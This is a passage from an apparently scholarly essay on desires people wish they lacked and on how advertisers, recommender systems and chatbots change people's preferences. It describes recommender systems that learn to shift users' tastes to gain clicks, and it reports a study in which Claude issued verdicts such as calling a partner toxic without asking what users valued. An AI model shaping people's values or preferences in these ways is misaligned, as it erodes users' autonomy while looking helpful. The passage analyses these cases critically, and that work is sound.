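The replication is strong evidence that people's views about what is good influence their judgments about the true self, but it doesn't show that second-order desires have no influence. The first two experiments described people who changed, not people who wished their desires were different. Lee and Feldman didn't repeat the third, partly because it involved religion, which they considered a sensitive topic and one on which American attitudes were changing fast.

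Knobe's stories don't settle the question either. In all three, Sandra rejects one of her desires, and only the desire changes from story to story. To test whether her rejection matters, researchers would have to keep the desire the same and change her attitude to it. They could add a fourth story in which Sandra craves heroin and is delighted to, like Frankfurt's willing addict. If people are less sure that this Sandra doesn't want heroin deep down, then her second-order desire matters to them along with the badness of heroin, whereas if they are just as sure, it makes no difference to them.

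If Knobe is right, Frankfurt's theory would lose some of its intuitive support, because readers who agree that the unwilling addict's craving is foreign may be reacting to the fact that it is a craving for a drug. Other philosophers should then be more careful about using addiction as their main example. But Frankfurt was trying to explain what it is to have a free will, and people can be wrong about that, or can use "true self" to mean something else. An addict might take the drug unfreely whatever anyone thinks about the addict's true self. Watson's objection that a second-order volition is just one more desire would also be unaffected.

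Watson's theory may have the same problem. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, argue that beliefs about the true self help explain why people's moral views affect their judgments of what someone values and whether someone is weak-willed. So when readers agree with Watson about which side of a conflict reflects a person's values, their own preference for that side may be influencing them. This is again a reason to distrust their agreement, but it doesn't show that the theory is false.

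The same bias could affect what people say about themselves. Lee and Feldman asked participants to rate how morally good and how morally bad their own true self was, on scales from 0 to 100. The average ratings were 83 for good and 15 for bad. People who think this well of themselves may disown a desire simply because they consider it bad. A smoker who says "that isn't really me" may wish not to crave cigarettes, or may only mean that smoking is a bad habit, and a survey could easily record both as the same second-order preference.

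## Observed practice: advertising, recommender systems and chatbots

A tobacco company earns as much from selling cigarettes to a smoker who wishes they didn't want to smoke as to one who is glad to smoke. Sellers therefore have much more reason to care about what people want than about what people wish they wanted.

### Unwelcome desires as a kind of pollution

Economists have often treated the origin of people's desires as outside their field. Stigler and Becker, in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, describe the common view that we can criticise people for satisfying their desires inefficiently but must take the desires themselves as given. On this view, a market works well if it gives people what they want, however they came to want it.

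John Kenneth Galbraith argued that businesses produce many of the desires they then satisfy, and that the central function of advertising is to create these desires. He called this the dependence effect. If an advertisement makes someone want a new car and the car then satisfies them, their satisfaction is a poor argument for having built it. Friedrich Hayek replied that we also get our desires for music, art and knowledge from other people, and nobody thinks this makes them less our own. Arrington (1982), in *Advertising and Behavior Control*, finds Hayek's reply plausible, and it seems to defeat any argument that relies only on where a desire came from.

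The economist David George makes a different argument, which doesn't depend on where the desire came from. *Preference Pollution* (George, 2001) holds that markets ignore people's desires about their desires, and that this is a failure even by the standard economic definition of efficiency. *Unpreferred Preferences* (George, 2001) attributes the failure to the lack of legal property rights in a person's preferences. Markets therefore change preferences for the worse too often and for the better too seldom, as judged by the person who has them.

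As an invented example, suppose a bakery can pump the smell of warm buns into the street at a cost of 1 per passer-by. A passer-by who smells it buys a bun, on which the bakery makes 3. The bun is worth 2 more to the passer-by than its price, but they would have given 5 to walk past without the craving. The bakery gains 3 − 1 = 2 and the passer-by loses 5 − 2 = 3, a combined loss of 1. The bakery goes ahead anyway because it doesn't have to compensate the passer-by. If it needed their permission, it would have to offer at least 3, which is more than the 2 it gains, so it would not produce the smell.

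Factory smoke causes the same problem when the factory doesn't have to pay the people who breathe it, which explains the title of George's book. The same argument applies to advertisements that benefit people. A greengrocer's advertisement that gave somebody a lasting taste for vegetables might be worth 5 to that person, but the greengrocer can't charge them for it, and they may buy vegetables elsewhere. If the advertisement costs 4 and brings in 1, the greengrocer won't make it.

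If the passer-by would rather not want buns, we can say what is wrong with the craving without calling anyone irrational. We could also describe the conflict without second-order preferences, as one between a present self who wants to diet and a future self who will want the bun. But George (1998), in *Coping Rationally with Unpreferred Preferences*, argues that this gives us a reason to side with the present self only if the future self will be clearly irrational. Somebody who eats a bun because they want one isn't clearly irrational.

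The argument is partly right, but companies do serve some second-order preferences. They sell nicotine patches, slimming clubs and apps that block other apps to people who wish they wanted something less. George's phrases "too often" and "too seldom" are therefore easier to defend than the claim that markets never satisfy such preferences. Companies still have a much stronger incentive to create cravings than to cure them, because a new craving may keep a customer buying for years and curing it loses that customer.

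George also argues that the problem has been growing, as people judge success more by market performance and produce less for themselves and more for sale. The book discusses gambling, consumer credit and sexual behaviour. But an increase in gambling shows only that more people gamble, or that the same people gamble more. To show that unwelcome desires have increased, we would also need to know whether the number of gamblers who wished they didn't want to gamble had risen faster than the number who were happy to.

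### Whether advertisements have this much power

Arrington accepts Frankfurt's test and thinks advertising passes it. He admits that an advertisement can give him a desire he disowns, and mentions a steak sauce whose name a repetitive commercial had fixed in his memory. But he fully accepts most of the desires advertising gives him, citing as evidence that he often buys the same product again without regret.

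Returning to a product is weak evidence of endorsement, because smokers who wish they didn't smoke also keep buying cigarettes. The absence of regret is better evidence. In the week-long Würzburg study, which used beepers to prompt people to report their desires, people said that about half of their desires didn't conflict with their goals at all, although most of those desires had little to do with advertising. These findings are compatible with George's argument, which doesn't require most advertised desires to be unwelcome, only that sellers produce more unwelcome desires than they would if they had to pay for them.

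Richard Lippke's objection to Arrington is more serious. According to Aylsworth's *Autonomy and Manipulation*, Lippke thinks that advertising promotes a whole consumer way of life as well as particular products. If it succeeds, people will approve of the desires it gives them, and Arrington's test will not detect the problem. George's test would fail too, since it also relies on people's own judgment of their desires. But Lippke's claim is hard to check, because someone content with their desire for a new kitchen may have absorbed decades of advertising or may simply like kitchens, and almost nobody has grown up without advertisements to serve as a comparison.

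In *Ethics and manipulation in advertising*, Michael Phillips replies to all of these critics by denying that advertising is powerful enough to justify their concern. He concedes that manipulative advertising would probably be unethical if it had the power they describe. After reviewing the research, he concludes that the critics vastly overrate its power to make people consume more or to dictate which brands they choose.

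If Phillips is right, Galbraith badly exaggerated how much businesses create demand. Phillips's argument is weaker against the bakery example, because an advertiser needs to persuade only enough people to cover its costs. A campaign that persuades one person in a thousand can be profitable. Any harm will fall mostly on people whose preferences are close enough that a small push changes their ranking. Phillips was writing in the 1990s, before advertisers could look for those people individually.

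### Tracking, profiles, timing and tests

Hanson and Kysar predicted that sellers would exploit the irregularities in people's choices because doing so is profitable. Sellers needn't understand psychology for this to happen. If one shop happens to arrange its prices so that people spend more, it will grow, and others will copy it. Zard applies this argument to online behavioural advertising, which selects advertisements for people based on their past behaviour.

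Zard describes how Google improved its search results by recording details that other search engines threw away, such as how people spelled their queries and how long they stayed on a page, and then used similar data to choose advertisements. A study Zard cites examined Android apps and found that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could track people in 88.4% of them, and Meta in 33.9%. A company can use such records to build a profile that includes things a person never told it.

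The American retailer Target did this with shopping records. It looked at what customers had bought when they were known to be pregnant, gave other customers a "pregnancy prediction" score, and sent those with high scores booklets about nappies. The score was useful partly because a person who has bought the same brands for ten years may be open to changing them in the month before a baby arrives. Zard treats such circumstances as one of three sources of vulnerability to manipulation, along with personal traits and an unequal relationship between seller and customer, and argues that the three add to one another.

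Advertisers can also run tests in which they randomly show people one of two versions of an advertisement, keep the version that sells more, and try it against a third. This gives them information they couldn't get just by watching people's choices. For example, someone who saw the two writers from the earlier arithmetic at their desks couldn't tell which of them a small push would send outside. An advertiser could find out by offering both of them a picnic on the first warm day of the year, and could record the answer for next time.

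A seller could exploit the "fluidity" that Zard describes by learning from experience when each person's ranking is likely to favour the sale, and making the offer then. The seller doesn't have to change anyone's priorities permanently, or even know what they are.

How often companies do this is less certain. In January 2023, the European Commission reported that it had screened 399 online shops and found manipulative practices in 148 of them, or about 37%. This is good evidence that shops try to influence people in ways regulators dislike, but not that they change what people want. A false countdown clock, for example, could work entirely by giving people a false belief about when an offer ends.

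### What more clicks can and cannot show

Behavioural advertising became Google's main source of revenue because people clicked on it more than on other kinds. Advertisers evidently value tracking highly. After Apple stopped apps from tracking iPhone users by default in 2021, Meta's share price fell by 26% as the company expected to lose $10 billion in revenue.

An advertisement can get many clicks by reaching people who already want the product. Target's customers were going to need nappies whether or not they got a booklet. The booklet may have changed where they shopped, and possibly their beliefs about prices, but it can't have had much effect on their desire for nappies. High sales among the people an advertiser targets therefore don't show that the advertisement changed what anyone wants. Only a comparison with similar people who didn't see the advertisement can show that it had an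 effect.

Sandra Matz and colleagues reported the best-known attempt at a comparison in 2017. They used Facebook likes to identify extraverted and introverted users, and showed them advertisements for a beauty retailer written to suit one group or the other. People who saw an advertisement that matched their personality were about one and a half times as likely to buy something as people who saw one that didn't. The relative difference was large, but the campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to only 390 purchases. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson pointed out the following year that Facebook's software decides which users see each advertisement, so the people who saw matching advertisements may have differed from the others to begin with.

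Even a perfect comparison wouldn't show whether the advertisement had changed the buyers' beliefs or their priorities. It also wouldn't show whether they were pleased to want the product, which is what George's argument is about.

The claim that targeted advertising exploits people's priorities is a reasonable inference. Companies collect the information they would need and have an incentive to use it, and the experiments on bets and wine show that people's preference rankings can shift in predictable directions. But nobody has shown how much of the revenue from targeted ads comes from changing what people want and how much comes from finding people who already want the product.

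### Recommender systems that change what they measure

An advertiser usually wants to sell a particular thing. A recommender system, such as the software that picks the next video on a website, may be built to keep people watching, regardless of which videos they watch. It might do this by learning what people like and providing it, but that may not be all it does.

The trouble is that its recommendations can affect what people like. Suppose a new user is equally likely to click on a cookery video or on a video of people quarrelling, with a chance of 0.5 for each. Suppose also that ten cookery videos would raise the chance of clicking on later ones to 0.6, and ten quarrels would raise the chance of clicking on later quarrels to 0.8. Over 100 recommendations, the expected number of clicks is

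Cookery: 10 × 0.5 + 90 × 0.6 = 59

Quarrels: 10 × 0.5 + 90 × 0.8 = 77

A system that maximises clicks over the whole period will recommend quarrels, even though the user had no preference for them at the start. This can happen without anyone intending it or knowing about it. If the system tries different sequences of recommendations on many users and keeps whichever gets the most clicks, it will find the sequence that gives users the taste that produces the most clicks. Its recommendations will then seem to serve the user well, because its records will show a user who loves quarrels.

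Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, describe this incentive and a related incentive to make users more predictable, which improves the system's predictions. They add that it is then hard to tell whether the system has learned about its users, the users have changed on their own, or the system has taught them to behave in a way that suits it.

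Their evidence that the effect occurs comes from simulations, in which researchers specify how artificial users respond to what they see. The calculation above also depends on an assumed response. If ten quarrels bored people instead, the chance of a click might fall to 0.3, and the system would do better by recommending cookery. Simulations can show what a system would do to people who respond in a certain way, but finding out how many people respond that way requires experiments on real users.

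Researchers have proposed several ways to remove a recommender system's incentive to change users' preferences. Tom Everitt and colleagues suggested choosing content according to the preferences users would have if they had never used the system, so that the system gains nothing by changing their actual preferences. Micah Carroll and colleagues suggested penalising the system for "unnatural" changes in preference, and treated the changes that would follow from random recommendations as natural. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues suggested preventing the system from changing preferences as a means of getting more clicks.

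Ashton and Franklin object that these proposals ignore whether the user welcomes the change. Somebody who joins a music service to learn to like jazz wants it to change their taste. Everitt's system would keep choosing songs to suit their original taste, and Carroll's would penalise the service for changing their taste faster than random songs would. Another user might develop the same taste from the same recommendations and wish they hadn't. No analysis of causes can distinguish the two cases, because the causes are the same, so the system needs information about which tastes each user wants to have.

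One paper sorts preferences by whether the person likes having them. A film that someone enjoys but wishes they didn't is a "guilty pleasure". Someone who dislikes exercise, and dislikes that about themselves, has a "guilty hatred". One of its authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, to avoid missing out on mushroom dishes. A system that learned only from clicks would presumably never recommend a mushroom recipe to this person again.

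A system can't respect people's second-order preferences without some information about them, but users can supply that information themselves, so the software doesn't have to infer it. A music service could offer listeners a button marked "teach me to like jazz". Khambatta and colleagues got usable answers by asking people what they would ideally prefer. Ashton and Franklin similarly propose that a system could warn users how a recommendation is likely to change them, as film classifications warn viewers about violence, or show users what it has inferred about their tastes and let them disagree.

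Both proposals have a weakness. A warning about how a video will change someone requires the system to predict that change, which is much harder than counting violent scenes. And Ashton and Franklin concede that a system that obeyed people's second-order preferences might try to change those too, and could then change the first-order ones with the user's full approval. They say nobody knows how easy this would be, but argue that second-order preferences are more stable, since a fast-food restaurant may change what a person wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. That is plausible for a single lunch, but a recommender system may have several hours a day for several years, which makes it more like the friend who teases the writer about ambition.

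### A million and a half conversations with Claude

A chatbot can influence people's priorities more directly than a list of videos, because people ask it what they should do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

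The researchers looked for three kinds of harm: a person's beliefs become less accurate, their value judgments stop reflecting their values, or their actions stop reflecting their values. By values they mean lasting principles rather than passing preferences, which is close to Watson's use of the word. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to leave a job. If talking to Claude leads them to give more weight to titles and pay than they normally would, and less to the creative fulfilment they care about, their value judgment is distorted. In the terms used here, Claude has changed their priority ranking in a way they wouldn't endorse.

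The researchers couldn't observe this directly, because a conversation rarely shows what somebody valued beforehand. Instead they had another copy of Claude rate the *potential* for distortion, so no researcher read the conversations. For values, the rating measured how far people handed their moral judgments over to Claude. Occasionally asking for its opinion counted as mild, regularly using it to decide what was right or wrong counted as moderate, and doing so systematically, perhaps while saying they trusted only its ethical guidance, counted as severe. The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had occurred, such as a person returning to say they regretted following the advice.

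| Kind of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it had occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Values | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases were rare, but at a rate of 1 in 2,100, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe cases daily. Problems of all three kinds were concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of them, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

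In the typical case involving values, someone described a partner, relative or colleague and asked questions such as "am I wrong?" Claude called the other person toxic or manipulative, or told the user to leave, without asking what the user cared about. Users seldom argued. Anthropic stresses that users sought these judgments and Claude complied, so nobody was pushing them towards a chosen end. Sabour and colleagues' advisers, by contrast, had a hidden aim. Claude's responses wouldn't be manipulation by Zard's definition unless someone intended the outcome.

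People can lose track of their own priorities by asking for someone else's. A user who hasn't decided whether loyalty matters more than self-respect may adopt Claude's answer, just as an undecided writer might adopt a friend's view of how much achievement should count. Whether this distorts the user's priorities depends on what they would have concluded without Claude, and perhaps on whether they are glad of the help.

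### How users rated the conversations

Users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true for beliefs, values and actions.

The share of conversations rated favourably fell below average where there were signs that values or actions had actually become distorted. This drop isn't very informative, because the researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs, and people who say they regret a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs up. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably, presumably because they thought the beliefs were true.

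The ratings matter because companies use people's approval to train chatbots, which could repeat the problem with the quarrelling videos. Sharma and colleagues tested for this with a preference model, a program trained to predict which of several answers people would prefer. They invented 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over somebody's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which ones the preference model scored highest. Choosing answers by these scores didn't much change how often they took over the person's judgment, whereas raw ratings might have rewarded Claude for deciding what people should value.

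A high rating may also be reasonable, since someone who has agonised for weeks about a relationship may be grateful for a clear answer and never regret it. Ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that asked them what they valued. People who rate conversations may also differ from other users.

### What the logs leave out

The zero in the table is the figure readers are most likely to misinterpret, because the researchers could detect a distorted value judgment only if the person recognised it and said so in the same conversation. They would have missed anyone whose priorities changed without their noticing, or who noticed a month later and told a friend. The case of the participants who remembered their new opinions as old ones suggests that the more completely a person's priorities change, the less likely they may be to report it.

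The figures for potential could instead be too high. They count people who handed over a judgment, even those who got back the answer their own values supported. Someone who asks a priest, a sister and a chatbot the same question may not rely on any of them, but the researchers could see only the conversation with the chatbot. The ratings were also approximate. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, so many moderate cases could have been rated severe.

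The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. Claude may have changed, people may have become more willing to discuss their troubles with it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Researchers could learn more from an experiment than from the logs. They could randomly assign people to either a chatbot that gives advice or one that asks them about their values, then compare the two groups' actual and desired priorities some months later.

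### Behaviour and preferences in the EU's AI Act

Consumer law has mostly protected people's beliefs. Zard recounts how regulators banned deceptive and subliminal advertisements but tolerated "puffery", which is vague exaggeration such as the slogan "the real thing" for a soft drink. Such a slogan is not false enough to forbid, and any effect it has is on what people want.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by banning some kinds of manipulation that needn't involve a lie. In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a draft that would forbid AI systems to use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, objected that the draft protected behaviour but not preferences. A system could change what people want now but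 affect what they do only much later, when it would be hard to connect their behaviour to the earlier change. They proposed that the Act also ban systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences.

The legislators didn't take this up. Article 5 of the Act as adopted in 2024 still refers to distorting behaviour. It bans a technique only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

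The gap that Franklin and colleagues identified therefore remains, though it is narrower than it looks. The Act covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective, and its preamble says that the harm may accumulate over time. A recommender system that slowly gave someone a ruinous taste for gambling could fall under the ban if it used a forbidden technique. But the ban almost certainly wouldn't cover a system that gave a million people a mild taste for quarrels they would rather not have, because no single person would suffer significant harm. George's argument predicts this kind of loss, which is small for each person and profitable for the seller.

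Adding the word "preferences" wouldn't have solved this by itself. Franklin and colleagues define a preference as any mental process that makes a person like or dislike something, and nearly every advertisement, film and conversation affects those. A court would need a way to decide which changes count as distortions. It could ask whether the person would rather not have changed, but it would then have to rely on what the person says about their own desires after somebody has influenced them.

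The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion that is open and respects people's autonomy. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final interpretation of the Act. According to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, including advertising that complies with the law, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. An advertiser who waits for the first warm day of the year to offer the writer a picnic probably doesn't violate the Act.

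## Moral arguments about changing what another person wants

An advertiser can wrong someone without breaking the law. To judge whether offering the writer a picnic on the first warm day wrongs them, we need to know what can make it wrong to change what another person wants. The answer also has to permit the ordinary influence of teachers, parents and friends, who change what people want all the time.

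### Missing the play

Zard cites a 2007 answer from the philosopher Eric Cave. Suppose a friend has grudgingly agreed to go to a play with you and wants to get out of it. You have a buried compulsion to check that the stove is off. Halfway to the theatre, the friend triggers it, and you both miss the opening. The friend hasn't used force, threats or fraud.

Cave distinguishes concerns from non-concern motives. Concerns are things a person consciously favours, such as seeing the play, while non-concern motives, such as the compulsion about the stove, are unconscious. Cave uses the term "motive manipulation" for cases where one person engages another's non-concern motive and so gets them to behave differently than they would have, given their circumstances and their initial ranking of concerns.

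Cave objects to motive manipulation on the basis of a principle called Modest Autonomy, which forbids making people less able to manage their own concerns. Managing concerns includes adding, dropping, reordering and revising them, as well as trying to achieve them. The principle protects this ability, not success in achieving the concerns. Someone who opens a hot dog stand opposite yours may cost you profits you care about a great deal, but you can still decide what matters to you as well as you could before. Cave treats motive manipulation as presumptively wrong, so a good enough reason could justify it.

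Your friend's trick could make you turn back in two ways. You might still think the play matters more than the stove, or your ranking might change so that you would rather check the stove than see the play. In the second case your behaviour matches your current priorities, but Cave compares it with your initial ranking, so both cases count as motive manipulation. This makes the account useful to Zard, who is worried about people changing how others order their desires.

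Cave also worries that motive manipulation can leave people with crippling conflicts between their motives. That seems to explain the harm to somebody who turns back reluctantly better than the harm to somebody whose ranking has changed, who may feel no conflict at all. The objection in the second case would have to be that someone else changed the ranking. But if the person whose ranking changed could put the play first again tomorrow, it isn't obvious that they have become any less able to manage their concerns.

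The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that defining manipulation by unconscious motives and similar ways of bypassing reason would exclude too much. Guilt trips and peer pressure wouldn't count. A teenager who smokes so that his friends won't laugh at him, for example, knows that he wants their approval. Cave can accept this because he never claimed that all manipulation works through unconscious motives. He also allows that appealing to someone's irrelevant concerns may be wrong for other reasons.

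But the objection limits how much Zard can get from Cave. Rokeach's students presumably knew that they wanted to be fair-minded, and the number that influenced the wine buyers wasn't one of their motives. So Modest Autonomy, as Cave applies it to unconscious motives, leaves out some of the clearest experimental cases of people's priorities changing.

### Anna and Paul

Other philosophers have proposed broader definitions, which are easiest to compare using a single case. Anna is an architect who leaves work at five to have dinner with her children. Her friend Paul wants her to join his firm, where people stay until nine. For two years he takes her to parties full of prizewinners, compliments her whenever she talks about her buildings, and looks bored when she mentions her family. He never tells her anything false. By the end, Anna would rather be admired than be home for dinner, and she takes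 the job.

One objection to Paul's behaviour is that Anna couldn't see what he was doing. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if its target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Paul's influence is probably covert, because if Anna wondered why her career had started to matter so much, she might put it down to the children being older.

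Suppose Anna realises in the third month what the parties are for, but keeps going to them. Susser and colleagues would say that Paul has tried to manipulate her and failed. They argue that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other, so Anna can discount Paul's compliments as she would a salesman's. This may be too optimistic, since in the experiment with the AI writing tool, warning people about its influence didn't stop their opinions from shifting.

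Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, gives several examples in which knowing about an influence doesn't protect a person from it. Zaire is an expert in online marketing who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why and does her best to ignore them, but begins to doubt her decision anyway. Klenk thinks the advertisers are manipulating her. Defenders of the covert view could answer that Zaire understands the advertisers' methods but not how the pictures affect her feelings. That answer is less convincing for Marianne, another of Klenk's characters, who knows that some of the people she follows on Twitter want to make her resentful but still becomes resentful.

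Klenk also objects that whether somebody is a manipulator shouldn't depend on how perceptive the target is. On the view Klenk criticizes, if Paul had treated Anna's sharper sister the same way and she had seen through him, he would have manipulated only Anna. Klenk adds that this view can make victims seem at fault for not noticing, and can encourage governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. As a partial reply, Susser and colleagues can say that Paul *tried* to manipulate both sisters and behaved equally badly to each. But this doesn't help with Zaire, because the advertisers may not have been trying to hide anything.

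Klenk himself thinks manipulators are careless about reasons. A manipulator aims to get somebody to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it will show that person any reasons they have for it. Paul chose the parties because flattery works on Anna. He would have chosen them even if they could teach her nothing about whether status is worth having, so he manipulates her whether or not she notices, and even if the change is good for her. Perhaps Anna had been bored for years and more ambitious work would suit her, but Paul didn't care whether the parties helped her to see that.

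Carelessness in this sense isn't always wrong. Parents often get small children to do things by whatever method works, because the children can't yet follow the reasons. Klenk counts this as manipulation but suspects that it is often permissible. We would therefore need a further argument to show that Paul has wronged Anna. Klenk also defines only what manipulators do, not what it is to have been manipulated, so we can't use the definition to decide whether Anna should be worried about her new priorities.

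Paul may never have admitted to himself that he wanted Anna to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar case by Kate Manne. In it, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks neglect her. The presents seem designed to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend this. If Joan is manipulating her relatives, Paul could be manipulating Anna while sincerely believing that he just likes taking her to parties.

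### Whether Anna has made a mistake

The encyclopedia also describes Robert Noggle's 2025 book, which treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an inappropriate emotion, or too much attention to something that hardly matters. It may also be an akratic choice, one made against the person's own better judgment. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle (2020) argues that manipulative pressure, like trickery, leads to a mistake, because it works only if the target gives in against their better judgment.

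Anna may have made mistakes of either kind. She might overestimate how much the prizewinners think of her, or focus so much on the parties that she forgets what dinner at home is like. If she stays late only because Paul sulks when she leaves, while believing she ought to go home, her choice is akratic.

Suppose instead that Anna has her facts right, has thought about both lives, and now just cares more about being admired. On Noggle's account, Paul has manipulated her only if putting status above family is itself a mistake, and people disagree about that. Philosophers who hold such views also disagree about whose standards to use. In his 1996 paper, Noggle used the influencer's. By those standards, Paul manipulates Anna if he secretly envies her home life, but not if he does exactly the same things while sincerely thinking that prizes matter more than family dinners.

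Giving in to pressure also probably doesn't always involve akrasia. A parent who buys a nagging teenager a new phone may have sensibly judged that some peace is worth the money. And the Stanford entry questions whether the badness of making a mistake can explain what is wrong with manipulation. People who discover that a friend has manipulated them often feel that the friend has violated something, and a mere mistake wouldn't make them feel that way.

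The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account of manipulation centres on this sense of violation. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) describes manipulation as influence that doesn't respect the victim's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". When an interviewer asked for a definition in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein illustrated manipulation by saying that he had worked on his book for 15 years, had two children and two dogs, and didn't know how he would cope if people found the book unconvincing.

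Paul shows little respect for Anna's capacity to choose if he tries hard to keep her from thinking about what she would be giving up. He would show more if he took her to the same parties but also asked how the children would feel about her new hours.

Klenk criticised an earlier version of this definition. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein 2015) counted an influence as manipulative if it didn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" the same capacity. Many harmless influences don't engage it, such as a hug that cheers somebody up. The newer wording seems to avoid this problem, since a hug needn't be disrespectful. But it makes whether an influence is manipulative depend on what counts as respect, and two people who disagree about whether Paul is manipulating Anna will probably also disagree about whether he respects her.

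Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong. The first is Kantian: manipulation deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. The second concerns welfare. Manipulators displace the choices of the people whose lives are at stake, and Sunstein says in the interview that those people generally know what they like.

The welfare argument works best if a person's tastes stay the same. Anna knew better than Paul how much she enjoyed dinner at home, which was a good reason to leave the decision to her. Two years later, she also knows better than anyone how much she enjoys being admired. If she takes the job for that reason, she is using her knowledge of her own tastes. The argument is therefore stronger against tricking people into choosing what they don't like than against changing what they like.

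### Where the definitions disagree

In each version of the story below, Anna ends up putting status above family.

| What Paul does | Covert influence? | Careless about reasons? | Induces a mistake? | Disrespects reflective choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters Anna without letting on why | Yes | Yes | Only if she gets something wrong | Yes |
| Tells Anna that he is flattering her into taking the job, and it works anyway | No | Yes | Only if she gets something wrong | Probably |
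| Secretly arranges for her to meet people who could show her what is good about the work | Yes, if he exploits a weakness | No | Only if she gets something wrong | Perhaps |
| Argues honestly that she is wasting her talent | No | No | Only if the argument misleads her | No |

The friend who secretly arranges useful meetings counts as a manipulator only if manipulation is defined by covertness, and the flatterer who confesses counts as one only if it is defined by carelessness. A ban on covert influence could therefore stop the secret meetings but allow the open flattery. Zard requires some aspect of the influence to be hidden, which is closer to the view of Susser and colleagues. Ashton and Franklin disagree and hold that people can be manipulated even when they are aware of it and know how it works.

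None of these definitions settles whether the change is bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation isn't wrong in itself, and that when it is wrong, it is because it infringes some other right. Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, accepts that a manipulative act might be good, for example if it protects a spouse from a serious health risk. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, add that manipulation may even increase people's autonomy by bringing their urges into line with their higher-order desires.

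In the encyclopedia's example, a woman called Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but feels tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Many people would think the friend was justified, but that honest encouragement would have been better if it had worked. Tonya can therefore be glad of the result and still have some complaint about the method. Conversely, Anna could come to regret a change that Paul brought about entirely by honest argument.

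### What Anna would have wanted without Paul

Teaching and friendship reorder people's desires too. A good piano teacher may get a child who would rather play football to look forward to practising. If a different friend had used parties and flattery to get an overworked Anna to care more about her children, many readers would mind less. Knobe's research suggests this is because people tend to see changes they approve of as bringing out a person's true self. A standard for judging such changes should rest on more than our preference for families over prizes.

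One possible standard is what the person would have wanted without the influence. Anna would presumably still put her family first if she had never met Paul. This standard is close to Cave's comparison with the initial ranking, and both detect the change even though Anna is now content. But it also rules out good changes, such as the piano teacher's, as does Everitt's similar proposal for recommender systems.

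It also isn't always clear which influence to imagine away. In the interview, Sunstein describes research in which college students wanted something like $50 or $100 to stay off social media for a month, but said they would pay to stay off it if everyone in their group stayed off too. Their preference for using it depended on other people using it. Similarly, if Paul had moved abroad, Anna might have picked up her ambition from her colleagues, and if everybody else had lost interest in prizes, she might have lost interest too.

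Removing all influence would also remove whatever priorities Anna's upbringing gave her. So this standard can show that Paul affected Anna's priorities, but not that he made them worse.

### "You'll thank me later"

Parents and teachers often justify their influence by the child's later approval. A child may hate practising at eight and be grateful at twenty. This seems a reasonable defence of the teacher, but the psychologists who reprogrammed Sally could use it too if she wakes up pleased with her new values.

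Regret is more informative than approval. Paul has good reason to want Anna to be happy with the change, so if she regrets it, she does so despite his efforts. A defender of this standard might therefore call an influence acceptable as long as the person doesn't come to regret it.

A case from the philosopher Krister Bykvist also causes trouble for this. Suppose that if you marry, you will prefer to be single, and if you stay single, you will prefer to be married. You will regret taking the advice of a friend who talks you into marrying, but also that of a friend who talks you out of it. Neither friend needs to be manipulating you, so it would be odd to conclude that both have wronged you.

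Comparing the strength of the regrets might help. If marriage would leave you a little wistful and single life would make you miserable, the friend who recommended marriage probably did you a favour. But you can't live both lives to compare them, and the married and single versions of you might disagree about what counts as misery.

The opposite pattern is probably more common. Anna might be satisfied with whichever life she ended up in, so she would approve of Paul's influence if he succeeded and be just as glad to have resisted it if he failed. Knowing that she would approve afterwards would then not help her decide whether to go to the first party.

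### Ideal reflection and the route to a new preference

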